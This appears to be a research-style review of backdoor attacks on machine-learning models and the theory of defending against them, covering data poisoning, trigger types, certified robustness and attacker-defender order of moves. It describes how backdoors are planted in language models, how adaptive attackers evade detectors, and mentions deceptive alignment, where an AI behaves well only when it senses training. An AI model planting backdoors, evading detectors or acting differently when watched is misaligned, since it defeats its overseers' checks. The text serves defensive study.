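# Committing to Backdoor Defences Before the Trigger Is Chosen: Order of Moves and Certified Robustness

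## Backdoors, triggers and kinds of defence

A backdoor is a hidden change to a machine-learning model that makes it misbehave on inputs carrying a trigger and behave normally on others. The trigger can be one particular input, a pattern, or a small change to an input. The attacker who planted the backdoor knows the trigger, but the person relying on the model usually does not and must still choose a defence, often one that the attacker can study beforehand. How much the defence can guarantee depends heavily on what each side chooses and in which order.

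Most research on backdoors concerns classifiers. A classifier is a function that takes an input, such as a photograph, and returns one label from a fixed set. In a neural network, the function depends on many adjustable values, called weights. Training searches for weights that make the network's labels match the correct ones on a collection of labelled examples, the training data. A test input is one that the classifier receives after training. Buyers and users normally judge a classifier by its accuracy on labelled examples kept out of training. A backdoored classifier can easily pass that check because those examples do not contain the trigger.

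In *BadNets* (2017), the standard image example, Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg trained a network to recognise US traffic signs. They added doctored photographs of stop signs to its training data, each labelled "speed limit" and showing a yellow square the size of a Post-it note near the bottom of the sign. The resulting network averaged 89.3% accuracy on ordinary photographs, against 90.0% for a network trained on clean data, but it labelled 90.3% of stop signs with the square as speed-limit signs. The researchers then stuck a real Post-it note on a stop sign near their office and photographed it. The network classified it as a speed-limit sign with 95% confidence.

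In text, the trigger is usually a word or phrase. Some of the earliest attacks on language models used a meaningless string such as "cf", according to *A Systematic Review of Poisoning Attacks Against Large Language Models* (2025). In a more recent attack, described in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025), each poisoned document began with up to 1,000 characters of ordinary text, followed by the trigger phrase and several hundred random tokens (word fragments). Models trained on a web-scale collection containing these documents wrote gibberish after the phrase and normal prose without it. In another experiment, the trigger made a chat model comply with harmful requests that it otherwise refused.

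### Poisoned data and supplied models

An attacker can put a backdoor into a model by data poisoning, which means adding, removing or altering training examples to change what the trained model does. Here the victim trains the model honestly, on data the attacker partly controls. Khaddaj, Leclerc and colleagues (2023) describe the attack formally in *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks*. The attacker sees a clean training set S and has a budget α, the fraction of S open to manipulation. The attacker picks at most α|S| examples, applies a trigger function to each, and replaces the originals with the results. The trigger function typically pastes in a pattern and changes the label. For the attack to succeed, a model trained on the new set must give the attacker's label on triggered inputs and perform about as well as before on clean inputs.

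An attacker can also plant a backdoor without changing any labels. In this clean-label attack, every doctored example keeps its correct label, so a person who checks the labels finds nothing wrong. Khaddaj and colleagues pasted hats onto photographs of cats and left the label as "cat". Adding a hat to a picture of something else then pushed the classifier towards "cat".

Researchers often state the attacker's budget as a percentage. The attacker in *Multi-Trigger Poisoning Amplifies Backdoor Vulnerabilities in LLMs* (2025) controls 3% of the examples used to teach a model to follow instructions. For large language models a percentage can mislead, and a defender who wants to bound the threat is better off counting documents. Souly and colleagues found that 250 documents were enough to backdoor every model they trained from scratch, from 600 million to 13 billion parameters, although the largest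 was trained on more than 20 times as much clean data as the smallest. Those documents made up 0.00016% of the 13-billion-parameter model's training tokens. The attack failed with 100 documents.

In the other route, the attacker trains the model or edits its weights afterwards, then supplies the finished model. Gu and colleagues imagine a user who sends a network design and training data to an outside company and accepts the returned weights if they reach a target accuracy on the user's private examples. Their traffic-sign network belongs to this route, even though they made it by poisoning their own training set, because a malicious trainer may use any method, including setting weights by hand. *Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in Computer Vision Domain* (Abbasi, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) adds cases in which the attacker tampers with a model file in a public repository or flips a single bit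 in the memory of the device that runs the model.

The backdoor can survive further training by the recipient. Gu and colleagues took a backdoored network for US traffic signs and retrained its last layers on clean photographs of Swedish signs. The new network scored 74.9% on clean Swedish signs and 61.6% on signs with the trigger. Retraining a US network without a backdoor in the same way gave 72.7% and 70.2%.

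A defender who trains on poisoned data still controls the training procedure, and can design it so that a few examples have little influence. But a defender who receives a finished model cannot do this, and the model may have been changed in ways that no training data would have produced.

### Forms of trigger

Theorists often study a trigger that is a single input. The backdoored model gives the wrong label on that input and agrees with the original model almost everywhere else. Christiano, Hilton and colleagues build their analysis on this case in *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation* (2024). Such a trigger suits an attacker who needs the model to fail only once.

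The yellow square is a fixed pattern that the attacker can conveniently reuse on any input. But because the same pattern has to work on many different images, defenders can search for it. Abbasi and colleagues report that tools for reconstructing a trigger from a model work well against reusable patches but poorly when the trigger varies between inputs.

A trigger can vary in this way when it is a secret small change that the attacker computes afresh for each input. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a bank that hires a company to train a classifier for loan applications. The company delivers an accurate classifier but keeps a secret key. With the key, it can find a slight change to any application, perhaps in the last digits of the requested amount, that makes the classifier approve the loan, and it can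 sell this service to applicants. Two altered applications need not have anything visible in common. The alterations resemble adversarial examples, which are small input changes that cause errors even in honestly trained models, but here the company creates the weakness deliberately and the key makes it easy to exploit on any input.

### Where a defender can act, and with what access

Surveys usually sort defences by when they are applied. *TimeGuard* (2026), a paper on forecasting models, lists defences before, during and after training, and while the model is in use. To work out what a defence can guarantee, it helps to sort defences by what the defender has to produce.

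A defence during training aims to produce a clean model from data that may contain poisoned examples. It may filter out suspicious examples before training, or limit how much any small group of examples can affect the result. Only a defender who runs the training can use it.

Inspection before deployment means judging whether a model has a backdoor without being given a suspect input. This is hard because the trigger could be almost anything. Goldwasser and colleagues proved, under standard cryptographic assumptions, that for some kinds of model an attacker can plant backdoors that no efficient inspection will find.

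Run-time detection means judging, when the model receives an input, whether that input is a trigger. Unlike an inspector, the defender now has the possible trigger itself as evidence. A common practical method perturbs the input and watches the predictions. If the label stays the same while most of the picture changes, a trigger may be keeping the label fixed. The system can then discard the input. *Kill it with FIRE* (2026) gives SentiNet and STRIP as examples of detectors that do this.

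Backdoor mitigation means producing safe outputs from a possibly backdoored model without first deciding whether it has a backdoor. Mitigation can therefore succeed even where detection is impossible. One version adds random noise to each input to try to destroy the trigger, and Goldwasser and colleagues showed that this can work if the defender knows a limit on the size of the attacker's changes.

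Published work is unevenly spread over these tasks. *SoK* (Abad, Krček and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 183 defence papers, of which nearly 60% start from an already trained model and 33% intervene during training.

A defender's options also depend on access to the model. A white-box defender has the complete description of the model, including its weights, while a black-box defender can only submit inputs and observe outputs. Some papers use the same terms for the attacker's access, which causes confusion. A white-box defender can do everything a black-box defender can, because it can run the model itself. A proof that a backdoor escapes white-box defenders is therefore stronger than a proof that it escapes black-box defenders, and a defence that needs only black-box access can be used more widely. Access to the training data is separate, and people who download a model often have the weights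 without the data.

### Tested and certified defences

The evidence for most defences is experimental. Researchers choose some known attacks, plant backdoors with them, apply the defence, and report how often the triggers still work. These results cover only the attacks tested, and an attacker who reads the paper can use a different one. Abad and colleagues found that papers almost never test a defence against an attacker who knows how it works. Over 73% of the defences they reviewed were tested on MNIST or CIFAR-10, two collections of very small images, and only about 20% of the papers used the harder ImageNet-1K. In more than 3,000 experiments of their own, they found that a defence's effectiveness varied substantially with the set-up.

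A certificate is a proof that a prediction stays the same under every change within a stated limit, called the budget. The budget may be a number of training examples or the size of a trigger. For instance, a certificate might establish that altering up to 20 training examples could not change the label the trained classifier gives a certain photograph. The defender needs no list of triggers, because the proof covers every trigger within the budget, including those nobody has thought of. Most such proofs rely on a vote among many models or many noisy copies of the data.

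A certificate guarantees nothing beyond its budget, and certifying a large budget reduces accuracy. Khaddaj and colleagues point out that one well-known method, by Alexander Levine and Soheil Feizi, can certify robustness to only a limited number of poisoned examples while keeping competitive accuracy. Khaddaj and colleagues explain that many of the features a good classifier relies on occur in only a few training examples, which seems to make this limit hard to avoid. A classifier that a few poisoned examples cannot sway will also learn little about rare features from a few clean ones.

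### Learning from random examples

Some of the sharpest results on run-time detection depend on how hard a class of functions is to learn. Learning is usually formalised as PAC ("probably approximately correct") learning, which Leslie Valiant introduced in 1984. Let F be a class of functions that label each input 0 or 1. Somebody picks a function f from F and a probability distribution D over inputs, and the learner knows neither. The learner receives m inputs drawn independently from D, each with its label under f, and must output a function h. The error of h is the probability that h(x) differs from f(x) on a fresh input x drawn from D.

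The class F is PAC learnable if, for every ε and δ between 0 and 1, some fixed algorithm given enough examples outputs a function with error at most ε, with probability at least 1 − δ. The number of examples needed may depend on ε and δ but not on f or D. The definition allows an error of ε because a finite sample always misses some detail, and a failure probability of δ because the sample may be unrepresentative. *Efficient* PAC learning also requires the algorithm to run in polynomial time, meaning its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem size.

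One worked example uses threshold functions on a line, which label x as 1 if x < a and as 0 otherwise, where a is the cut-off. The true cut-off is a\*, and the learner places its own anywhere between the largest example labelled 1 and the smallest labelled 0. The error can exceed ε only if a stretch of the line next to a\*, on one side or the other, has probability ε under D and contains no example. The probability that all m examples miss a given stretch of this kind is (1 − ε)^m, which is at most e^(−εm). There are two sides, so the chance of failure is at most 2e^(−εm), which falls to δ once m reaches ln(2/δ)/ε. With ε and δ both at 0.05, 74 examples are enough, whatever the distribution.

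How hard a class is to learn depends on its VC dimension, named after Vladimir Vapnik and Alexey Chervonenkis, rather than on how many functions it contains. There are infinitely many thresholds, for example, yet they can be learned. A class *shatters* a set of inputs if its functions produce every possible assignment of 0s and 1s to those inputs, and the VC dimension is the size of the largest set that the class shatters. Thresholds shatter any single point, since a cut-off to its right gives it a 1 and a cut-off to its left gives it a 0. They cannot shatter a pair x₁ < x₂, because any cut-off that gives x₂ a 1 also gives x₁ a 1. The VC dimension of thresholds is therefore 1. For intervals, which label 1 everything between two cut-offs, it is 2. A class is PAC learnable exactly when its VC dimension is finite, and the number of examples needed grows roughly in proportion to it.

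The same number measures how much room a class leaves for a backdoor. To make a threshold function give the wrong label at some input, an attacker has to move the cut-off past that input, which also changes the label of every input in between. If the input is far from the cut-off, ordinary testing will expose the change. In a class that shatters a thousand inputs, the attacker can flip the label of any one of them without changing the other 999.

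## Who chooses what, and in which order

A programmer can write a filter for almost any trigger the defender already knows, such as one that rejects photographs with a yellow square or deletes the string "cf" from incoming text. Such filters don't help a defender who has to install a defence without knowing the trigger, and who therefore needs one defence that stops every trigger.

The weak and strong statements differ only in the order of ∀ ("for every") and ∃ ("there is"). Let d be a defence and t a trigger. The weak statement, ∀t ∃d (d stops t), allows the choice of d to depend on t. The strong statement, ∃d ∀t (d stops t), requires a single d that stops every t. A committed defence has to make the strong statement true, at least for some large set of triggers. The defender fixes the procedure in advance and the attacker can study it, although any random draws it makes may stay secret.

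*Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) describes how the weak statement can hold while the defender keeps losing. If the trigger is a single word, blocking it ends the attack. But an attacker can also train a model to respond to a writing style or a type of sentence structure. There is no limit to the number of inputs that fit such a rule, so the attacker can write a new trigger each time the defender blocks one.

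The order of quantifiers also affects how hard a question is to answer by computer. *Security Properties of Neural Networks as Decision Problems* (Wurm, 2026) classifies questions about networks this way. Checking robustness takes one quantifier, because it means asking whether every input in some region gets the right label. Looking for a reusable trigger takes two, because it means asking whether there is a pattern that produces the attacker's label on every input it is added to. Wurm studied this question for networks built from ReLU units, a common type, and for patterns whose values come from a finite list. It sits one level above robustness checking in the polynomial hierarchy, a series of increasingly hard classes of problem. Unless the hierarchy collapses, which most complexity theorists doubt, no algorithm can answer the trigger question with a polynomial number of robustness checks.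 This result concerns the worst case, so particular networks may still be easy to search.

### What each side knows

"Order" here means order of information, which can differ from order in time. Suppose a defender installs a filter on Monday and an attacker picks a trigger on Tuesday without being able to inspect the filter. The attacker's choice cannot depend on the defender's, so the game is the same as if they had chosen simultaneously. *A Game-Theoretic Taxonomy and Survey of Defensive Deception for Cybersecurity and Privacy* (Pawlick, Colbert and Zhu, 2017) likewise defines simultaneous games as those in which each player commits before knowing the other's move.

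A defence can also count as the earlier move even if it is applied after the attack. If a laboratory plans to filter its training data next month with a published method, an attacker who plants poisoned documents today can read the publication and design them to pass the filter, so the laboratory has in effect already moved. Inspectors and run-time detectors both act after the attacker has chosen the trigger, but only the detectors have access to it.

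### A game with k triggers

Suppose there are k ≥ 2 possible triggers, and the defender's filter can block exactly one. The attacker wins if the chosen trigger gets through.

The player who sees the other's choice before choosing always wins, even though the triggers and filters stay the same. If the attacker can see the installed filter, the attacker uses one of the k − 1 triggers it doesn't block. If the defender sees the trigger before choosing a filter, the defender installs the one that blocks it.

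If the defender picks one of the k filters uniformly at random and hides the result, the filter has a 1/k chance of blocking whatever trigger the attacker uses. Knowing that the choice is uniform does not help the attacker, because every trigger is equally likely to be blocked.

The defender cannot guarantee a better than 1/k chance of blocking the trigger. Let qᵢ be the probability that the defender blocks trigger i. These probabilities add up to 1, so at least one of them is no larger than 1/k, and an attacker who knows them will use that trigger. The attacker can also limit the defender to 1/k by choosing the trigger uniformly at random, since every filter then has the same chance of being the right one, even if the attacker announces the odds first.

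An even draw is best only because the triggers here are equally harmful. Suppose instead that one trigger causes a loss of 1 if it gets through and the other causes a loss of 3. If the defender blocks each half the time, the attacker uses the more harmful one and the expected loss is 1.5. If the defender blocks the more harmful one with probability 3/4 and the other with probability 1/4, the expected loss is 0.75 whichever trigger the attacker uses (3 × 1/4 or 1 × 3/4). Any other split would raise the expected loss from one of the triggers, and the attacker would use that one.

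These games are instances of the minimax theorem, which John von Neumann proved in 1928. It applies when two players have finitely many options each and one player's gain is the other's loss. Let q be the defender's odds over defences, p the attacker's odds over triggers, and P the probability that the defence stops the trigger. Then

max over q of min over t of P(q, t) = min over p of max over d of P(d, p).

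On the left, the defender announces the probabilities of each defence and the attacker replies with a trigger, while on the right the attacker first announces the probabilities of each trigger and the defender replies with a defence. In the game with k triggers, the left side would be 0 and the right side 1 if neither player could randomise. With random draws, both sides equal 1/k.

If the defender chooses a defence at random and keeps the choice hidden, it no longer always loses, but with a thousand triggers it succeeds only once in a thousand attempts. To be useful, a committed defence has to stop many triggers at once, even when it is chosen at random.

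The draw also has to stay hidden. *LLM-Stackelberg Games* notes that in theory the second player may know the first player's odds of choosing each action, but in practice the second player more commonly sees only the action taken.

*LLM-Stackelberg Games* (2025) therefore defines a best reply in terms of the observed action. This matters for the filter when the attacker can try more than once. If the defender draws one filter and keeps it, the attacker fails at most once before finding a trigger that works, and can then reuse it. If the defender draws a new filter for every input, each attempt has a 1/k chance of being blocked.

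### Leaders and followers

In a Stackelberg game, named after the economist Heinrich von Stackelberg, one side commits and the other replies. As MacQueen and Wright (2020) describe it in *Game-Theoretic Malware Detection*, the leader first assigns a probability to each available action. The follower sees these probabilities and chooses a reply. The leader's action is then drawn at random according to the probabilities, so the follower replies without knowing which action it will be.

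Security researchers usually treat the defender as the leader. *Zero-determinant Strategy for Moving Target Defense* (2026) attributes this to attackers' ability to watch and analyse a defence before they act. The leader therefore works out the attacker's best reply to each possible defence, then chooses the defence for which that reply does the least damage.

MacQueen and Wright applied this to antivirus software. In their data, none of 86 tools detected more than 84% of the vulnerabilities that malware files exploited, and running all the tools would cost too much. A company that always runs the same few leaves gaps that attackers can find. They computed the best probabilities for randomly drawing a set of up to four tools. In their simulations, drawing with these probabilities worked better than always using the set with the best historical record or drawing uniformly at random.

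Some leaders cannot hide the result of their random draw from the follower. In *Game-Theoretic Modeling of Stealthy Intrusion Defense against MDP-Based Attackers* (2026), the defender chooses which points of a computer network to protect, and the attacker sees the choice with certainty and plans a route accordingly. The defender therefore picks the points that minimise the success of the attacker's best route. A visible defence can still help here if the attacker has few good routes, but it is useless in the game with k triggers, because the attacker can always choose an undefended trigger.

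Announcing the odds is harmless in the game with k triggers because the two sides' interests are exactly opposed. They are not exactly opposed in MacQueen and Wright's game, where false alarms also reduce the defender's payoff and the effort of an attack reduces the attacker's. Panaousis, Karapistoli and colleagues (2016), in *Game Theoretic Path Selection to Support Security in Device-to-Device Communications*, studied phones that relay messages and scan them for malware. They proved that the defender's best odds are the same whether the attacker watches first, both sides choose at once, or the defender prepares for the worst. Their proof covers exactly opposed interests and payoffs that differ from these by a positive scaling.

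These results fit Kerckhoffs's principle, an older rule of cryptography that a system should stay secure when the enemy knows everything about it except a short secret key. A defender can calculate the protection that a hidden draw gives, such as the 1/k figure, but not how long a method will stay secret, since attackers may learn it from a publication, a leaked file or repeated tests. Kaneko also applies the principle to the attacker, assuming that the defender knows the attacker's whole training procedure except the rule that decides which inputs are triggers.

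### The choices in a real attack

A real attack involves more choices than a filter and a trigger. Somebody or something determines:

- the data distribution, meaning which inputs the model will meet and how often;
- the clean function, which gives the labels the model ought to give;
- the defence procedure;
- the random draws that the procedure makes;
- the poisoned data or the altered model;
- the trigger;
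- the test input on which the attacker hopes for an error.

When the trigger is a single input, choosing the trigger also chooses the test input. With the yellow square, the two choices are separate. The attacker chooses the square before training, because the doctored photographs have to show it, and the image of the stop sign comes later from a passing car. The company that keeps a secret key to a bank's loan classifier can work out the alteration even later, after reading the application.

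Theorists have studied several ways of dividing these choices between the two sides. The defendability game comes from Christiano and colleagues. *Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2024) defines backdoor mitigation. In targeted poisoning, the attacker corrupts training data to cause an error on one particular test input. *On Optimal Learning Under Targeted Data Poisoning* (Hanneke, Mahmoody and colleagues, 2022) analyses this setting, and *Agnostic Learning under Targeted Poisoning* (Chornomaz, Koren and colleagues, 2025) sets it out as a sequence of steps. The last column of the table describes certificates against poisoned training data. The numbers in the table give the order of play, and an attacker knows everything settled at lower numbers.

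| Choice | Defendability | Mitigation | Targeted poisoning | Certification |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defence procedure | 1. Defender | 1. Defender | 1. Defender (a learning algorithm) | 1. Defender (a training procedure) |
| Data distribution | 2. Attacker | 2. Nature | 2. Attacker | No assumption needed |
| Clean function | 2. Attacker | 2. Nature | 2. Attacker, through the distribution | No assumption needed |
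| Trigger or target | 3. Chance | 4. Attacker | 3. Chance | 3. Anyone, within the budget |
| Altered model or data | 4. Attacker | 3. Attacker | 4. Attacker | 3. Anyone, within the budget |
| Test input | 5. Chance: the trigger or an ordinary input | 4. Attacker | The target from step 3 | 2. Anyone |
| Defence's random draws | Last, hidden | Last, hidden | Hidden or visible, depending on the version | Depends on the method |

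"Nature" is the game theorist's name for circumstances that neither player controls.

In the defendability game, the defender receives either the clean function with an ordinary random input or the altered function with the trigger, each with probability 1/2, and must tell which. Christiano and colleagues also state the game as a string of quantifiers. A class of functions is defendable with confidence 1 − δ if there is a detector such that, for every distribution D and every clean function f,

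the average over triggers x\* drawn from D of [the minimum over altered functions f\* of the detector's chance of winning] ≥ 1 − δ.

The minimum is inside the average over triggers, so the attacker may tailor the altered function to each trigger, but f must be the same for all triggers because it is chosen outside the average.

Hanneke and colleagues' measure of risk for targeted poisoning has the same structure. Let S be a clean sample of n examples, and let the attacker replace up to a fraction η of them. The risk is the probability, over a random S and a random labelled target (x, y), that *there exists* a modified sample S′ within this limit that causes the learner to misclassify x. Because "there exists" is inside the probability, the attacker can choose the replacements after seeing the target.

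The effect can be large. Suppose 100 targets are equally likely and that, for each one, some permitted set of changes to the data makes the learner fail on that target and no other. An attacker who sees the target first always succeeds, while one who has to alter the data first succeeds 1% of the time. This is the game with k triggers, with the two sides' roles exchanged. Older theories of malicious noise in training data assumed a weaker attacker, who had no knowledge of the target.

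Goldwasser and colleagues point out that their mitigation setting inverts the defendability game. In defendability, the attacker chooses the distribution and the trigger is random, whereas in mitigation the distribution comes from nature and the attacker chooses the input. Because the attacker chooses the input, the defender must know in advance what kind of distribution it faces, for instance one whose labels lie close to a linear function. The definition also fixes the target clean behaviour before the attacker picks a model, so the attacker cannot influence that target.

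Neither setting is simply harder than the other. In *The Good, the Bad and the Ugly*, Głuch, Nagarajan and colleagues (2024) likewise call their own definition incomparable with defendability. In their game, the defender trains a classifier on a fixed task, the attacker studies it and sends a batch of inputs, and the defender must either answer them accurately or raise an alarm. Their attacker has less control over the distribution than the attacker in defendability, but more over the inputs. Anyone relying on a theorem therefore has to check the order of play it assumes. A guarantee for randomly drawn triggers does not cover the bank, because its supplier chooses the model and its customers choose their applications.

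Certification gives the attacker the most freedom within the budget, because the attacker's options do not depend on chance. Hanneke and colleagues describe a certifying learner as one that returns each label with a budget of k replaced training examples. The defender may compute k from data that already contain poison. If these data differ from the clean data in at most k examples, the guarantee covers the clean data too, so training on them would have given the same label. The budget can also limit the trigger itself, as in *RAB* (2020), which describes a certificate that covers every trigger pattern up to a certain size. Neither kind of certificate guarantees that the label is correct, and a learner can always return the worthless guarantee k = 0.

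### When the attacker chooses the trigger

The attacker in the defendability game may choose almost everything except the trigger. Christiano and colleagues included this restriction because detection would otherwise be impossible in general.

Take two functions, f and g, that agree almost everywhere but disagree at an input x\*. Whichever function came first, the other is the backdoored version, and x\* is its trigger. Whether a function is backdoored therefore depends on its history, but the defender sees only the function and the input. A trigger may still look unusual for the function the defender has, but an attacker with enough control can prevent that.

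Christiano and colleagues give an example in which the attacker knows the trigger before choosing the clean function. An attacker who picks the trigger can arrange this without any help. Let the inputs be strings of n bits, all equally likely, and let the class contain one function for each string s, which labels s as 1 and every other string as 0. The attacker proceeds as follows:

1. Draw a string s at random, and take the function that singles out s as the clean function.
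2. Choose s as the trigger.
3. Draw another string r at random, and supply the function that singles out r as the backdoored one.

The two functions disagree only at s and r, which for n = 20 is about two inputs in a million. In both the clean and backdoored cases, the defender receives a function that singles out one input, together with an unrelated random input. The function singles out s in the clean case and r in the backdoored case, where the unrelated input is s. The attacker has hidden the backdoor by removing an exceptional label instead of adding one. Apart from a small correction for the chance that two draws coincide, the cases look alike, so no detector can do better than tossing a coin, even with unlimited computing power.

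The defender's difficulty comes from the order of play rather than the richness of the class, which has VC dimension 1, the same as threshold functions. Changing the order removes the difficulty. If the attacker must name the clean function before the trigger x\* is drawn at random, the trigger will almost certainly differ from s, so its clean label will be 0. To change that label, the attacker must supply the one function in the class that singles out x\*. The defender can then flag any input that the function labels 1. This raises a false alarm with probability 2⁻ⁿ and misses a trigger only if x\* equals s, which has the same probability. The defender's chance of winning rises from 1/2 to 1 − 2⁻ⁿ.

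Some classes remain defensible even when the attacker chooses the trigger. With thresholds on a line, if the attacker may change the labels of at most a fraction ε of inputs, then at most that fraction lies between the trigger and the new cut-off. A defender who knows the distribution can reject all inputs within that fraction of the new cut-off on either side, which catches every trigger and rejects at most a fraction 2ε of ordinary inputs. For the class of single-string functions, this approach would mean rejecting everything, because any input could be the exception that the attacker removed.

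Assuming a random trigger is fair when the attacker wants a model to fail on a case that somebody else will supply, but not when the attacker can design the input. Christiano and colleagues also discuss a case with no human attacker, *deceptive alignment*, in which an advanced AI system learns to cooperate when it detects signs of training and to stop when those signs are missing. They use backdoors as an analogy for this, but name the random trigger as its flaw. Inputs that set off the bad behaviour would arise from the model's design and training data, and nothing would force that behaviour to work for a randomly drawn trigger. A detector that succeeds only because the trigger is random might therefore fail.

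## What happens to defences built around known triggers

A defence that stops known triggers may still fail against an *adaptive attacker*, who knows the defence and changes the attack to get round it. Abad and colleagues count about 58% of papers as testing against such an attacker (55% at AI conferences and 67% at security conferences), although they also write that papers almost never do. The attacks that papers test tend to be old, and the newest of the five most common dates from 2021.

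Abad and colleagues then ran 15 defences themselves against five attacks, using three image collections, four network designs and several amounts of poison. On CIFAR-100, a collection of small pictures, two of the defences cut the success rate of simple triggers to 1% or less and kept accuracy between 60% and 70%. On the harder ImageNet-1K, Metasift was the only defence that stopped the attacks without ruining the classifier's accuracy. Yet on CIFAR-100, Metasift stopped a clean-label attack only by cutting accuracy to below 10%.

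The researchers did not tailor any of the five attacks to a defence, so these failures came from a change of data or trigger, before any attacker had responded to the defences. They also left every defence on its default settings, which they say probably understates how well some of them work. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026), the final report of a US intelligence research programme, describes a similar weakness in detectors, which often overfitted to the example models used to train them. A detector that worked on image models often failed on language models.

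Attackers who adapt to a defence can do much more damage. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) cites Nasr and colleagues, who tested twelve defences against prompts that trick language models into misbehaving. The attack success rates originally reported for many of these defences were near zero, but adaptive attacks got past most of the twelve more than 90% of the time.

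### Removing one trigger

A defender who finds a trigger can retrain the model to ignore it. In *Removing the Trigger, Not the Backdoor*, Abad, Franch and colleagues (2026) tested whether this also removes the backdoor. They trained two common image networks, ResNet-18 and VGG-19, on three datasets of small images, and poisoned 5% or 10% of the images. The trigger was a white square, a faint overlaid picture, a slight warping of the image, or a pattern generated separately for each image.

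For each backdoored network, the researchers estimated how the trigger shifts the network's internal representation of an image. They then searched for other small changes to an image that cause a similar shift and produce the attacker's label. Before any repair, these *alternative triggers* worked between 63% and 100% of the time, depending on the network, the data and the original trigger.

They then repaired ResNet-18 networks trained on CIFAR-10, which has ten labels, so chance is about 10%. After repair with BAN, the original triggers worked 9% to 21% of the time and the alternatives 74% to 87%. After repair with NAD, the original triggers worked 8% to 10% of the time and the alternatives 63% to 85%.

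Even a defender who had the exact original trigger could not remove the backdoor. Retraining on correctly labelled images containing the trigger brought its success close to chance, except for the trigger that varied by image. Alternative triggers often still worked, however, and retraining on those instead did not stop new ones from working. On the CIFAR-10 network with the white square, a fresh search succeeded 97% of the time.

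These figures may overstate how much of the backdoor survives. Clean networks have adversarial examples too, and Abad, Franch and colleagues do not report running the same search on one. An ordinary search for adversarial examples, given no information about the backdoor beyond the target label, reached 98% on the CIFAR-10 network with the white square. They reply that their alternatives follow the same internal direction as the original trigger, but that direction points strongly towards the attacker's label, so almost any change that produces the label would tend to follow it. Their experiments still show that a low success rate for the original trigger is poor evidence that a repaired model is safe.

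Li, Zhai and colleagues (2020), in *Rethinking the Trigger of Backdoor Attack*, had found that attacks with a fixed trigger weaken when the trigger's appearance or location changes at test time. The two findings are compatible, because a trigger computed from the model itself can succeed where a haphazardly changed one fails.

Backdoors in language models seem to depend less on the exact trigger. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) reports that substitute words also activated the backdoors it studied, and that moving the trigger within the prompt made little difference. In a post on defending against data poisoning, Hughes, Xing and colleagues tried thousands of words on backdoored models with between 1 billion and 70 billion parameters (adjustable weights). Many words besides the planted one made the models comply with harmful requests. Two automated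 searches for harmful prompts found general-purpose strings of this kind but never the planted trigger. A third method, which measured how sharply each word disturbed the model's refusals, recovered the trigger 42% of the time. A defender who finds a string that works has found a real weakness, but the attacker may plan to use a different one.

### Reading a trigger from the weights

Khilar (2026), in *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, tried to find the planted trigger without running the suspect model. The method applies to a language model that has been fine-tuned (trained further) from a base model the defender trusts. It calculates how strongly the difference between the suspect's weights and those of a trusted reference model acts on each token in the vocabulary. The raw scores are almost useless, because two unrelated clean fine-tunes of the same base model give similar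 rankings (a correlation of 0.78). Khilar therefore compares each token's score with its usual score in a handful of clean fine-tunes, and reports the token that stands out most.

The main tests used two small models, SmolLM2-360M and GPT-2-medium, fine-tuned to answer questions about capital cities. A trigger phrase such as "Quartz ledger:" made them agree with whatever wrong answer the user suggested. Khilar finalized the scoring method before inventing new trigger phrases to test it on. For all 14 ordinary backdoors, the token that the method ranked highest was part of the trigger phrase. Khilar then took the role of the attacker.

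| Attacker | Trigger token found |
|---|---|
| Ordinary backdoor | 14 of 14 |
| Leaves some of the examined layers untouched | 12 of 14 |
| Does the same, then disguises those layers | 10 of 12 |
| Trains much more slowly or quickly than the defender expects | 4 of 4 |
| Leaves all the examined layers untouched | 4 of 8 |
| Does the same, then disguises those layers | 0 of 16 |
| Trains the model to score low on the detector | 0 of 8 |

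When the last attacker evaded the detector, the backdoor still worked every time and accuracy on ordinary questions did not change. One of Khilar's methods for disguising all the examined layers destroyed the backdoor in four of eight models, but another destroyed it in none of eight.

Khilar had also tried choosing which layers to examine based on the suspect model's weights. Attacks that took little compute beat two rules of this kind, and a third looked likely to fail against a longer attack. An attacker who controls the weights can use such a rule to steer the defender towards harmless layers. The final version examines an almost fixed set of layers, which prevents this steering, but the attacker then knows which layers to avoid.

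In all eight models trained against the detector, the trigger still ranked first in at least one of the places examined, and dropped from first place only when Khilar combined the scores. Reporting the top token from every place would have caught it. But Khilar has not measured how many false alarms the longer list would raise, and an attacker could presumably train against that too. The evidence covers only one artificial task and no model above half a billion parameters. Finding the trigger also does not remove the backdoor. When Khilar restored every examined weight to its original value, the attack still worked 97% of the time.

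### Why every defence assumes something

Khilar's detector depends on an assumption about where a trigger leaves its mark. Khaddaj and colleagues argue that no defence can do without some such assumption. Their argument concerns a defender who inspects training data, and it has five steps:

1. A trigger is a feature, meaning a property that an input either has or lacks. "Contains a yellow square" is a feature in the same sense as "contains cat ears".
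2. Natural features can do the work of a trigger. Adding a tennis ball to a photograph pushes an ImageNet classifier towards the label "tennis ball", although nobody has tampered with the data. Antlers do the same for "deer" in CIFAR-10.
3. An attacker can plant a feature that looks natural. Correctly labelled pictures of cats in hats could have got into the data honestly.
4. Nobody has a formal description of natural images that would settle which features belong in the data. Older statistical methods for handling corrupted data rely on such descriptions, for instance that the clean points roughly follow a bell curve.
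5. A defender who sees only the data therefore has no basis for treating an attacker's hats differently from a photographer's. To tell them apart, the defender must assume something about the data or the attack.

The second and third steps rest on examples, which show that some triggers look natural but not how many do. These examples are enough to rule out a detector that catches every trigger without assumptions, much as the symmetry between a clean function and its backdoored version rules out such a detector at run time. They don't show that conspicuous triggers, such as a yellow square on a stop sign, are hard to find.

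The distinction may also matter less to a defender who wants to fix every exploitable weakness, whoever caused it. Reese and colleagues call weaknesses like the tennis ball "natural trojans" and report that some methods for detecting backdoors can help find and fix them. The defender still has to decide which features to keep, because an accurate classifier needs most of them.

An attacker can violate each of the common assumptions behind these defences. Some defences rely on poisoned examples forming a separate cluster inside the network, and Khaddaj and colleagues cite attacks that prevent this. Others rely on the trigger being small, but a hat used as a trigger can be large. Still others rely on poisoned examples not helping the model on clean data, but in a clean-label attack they can help.

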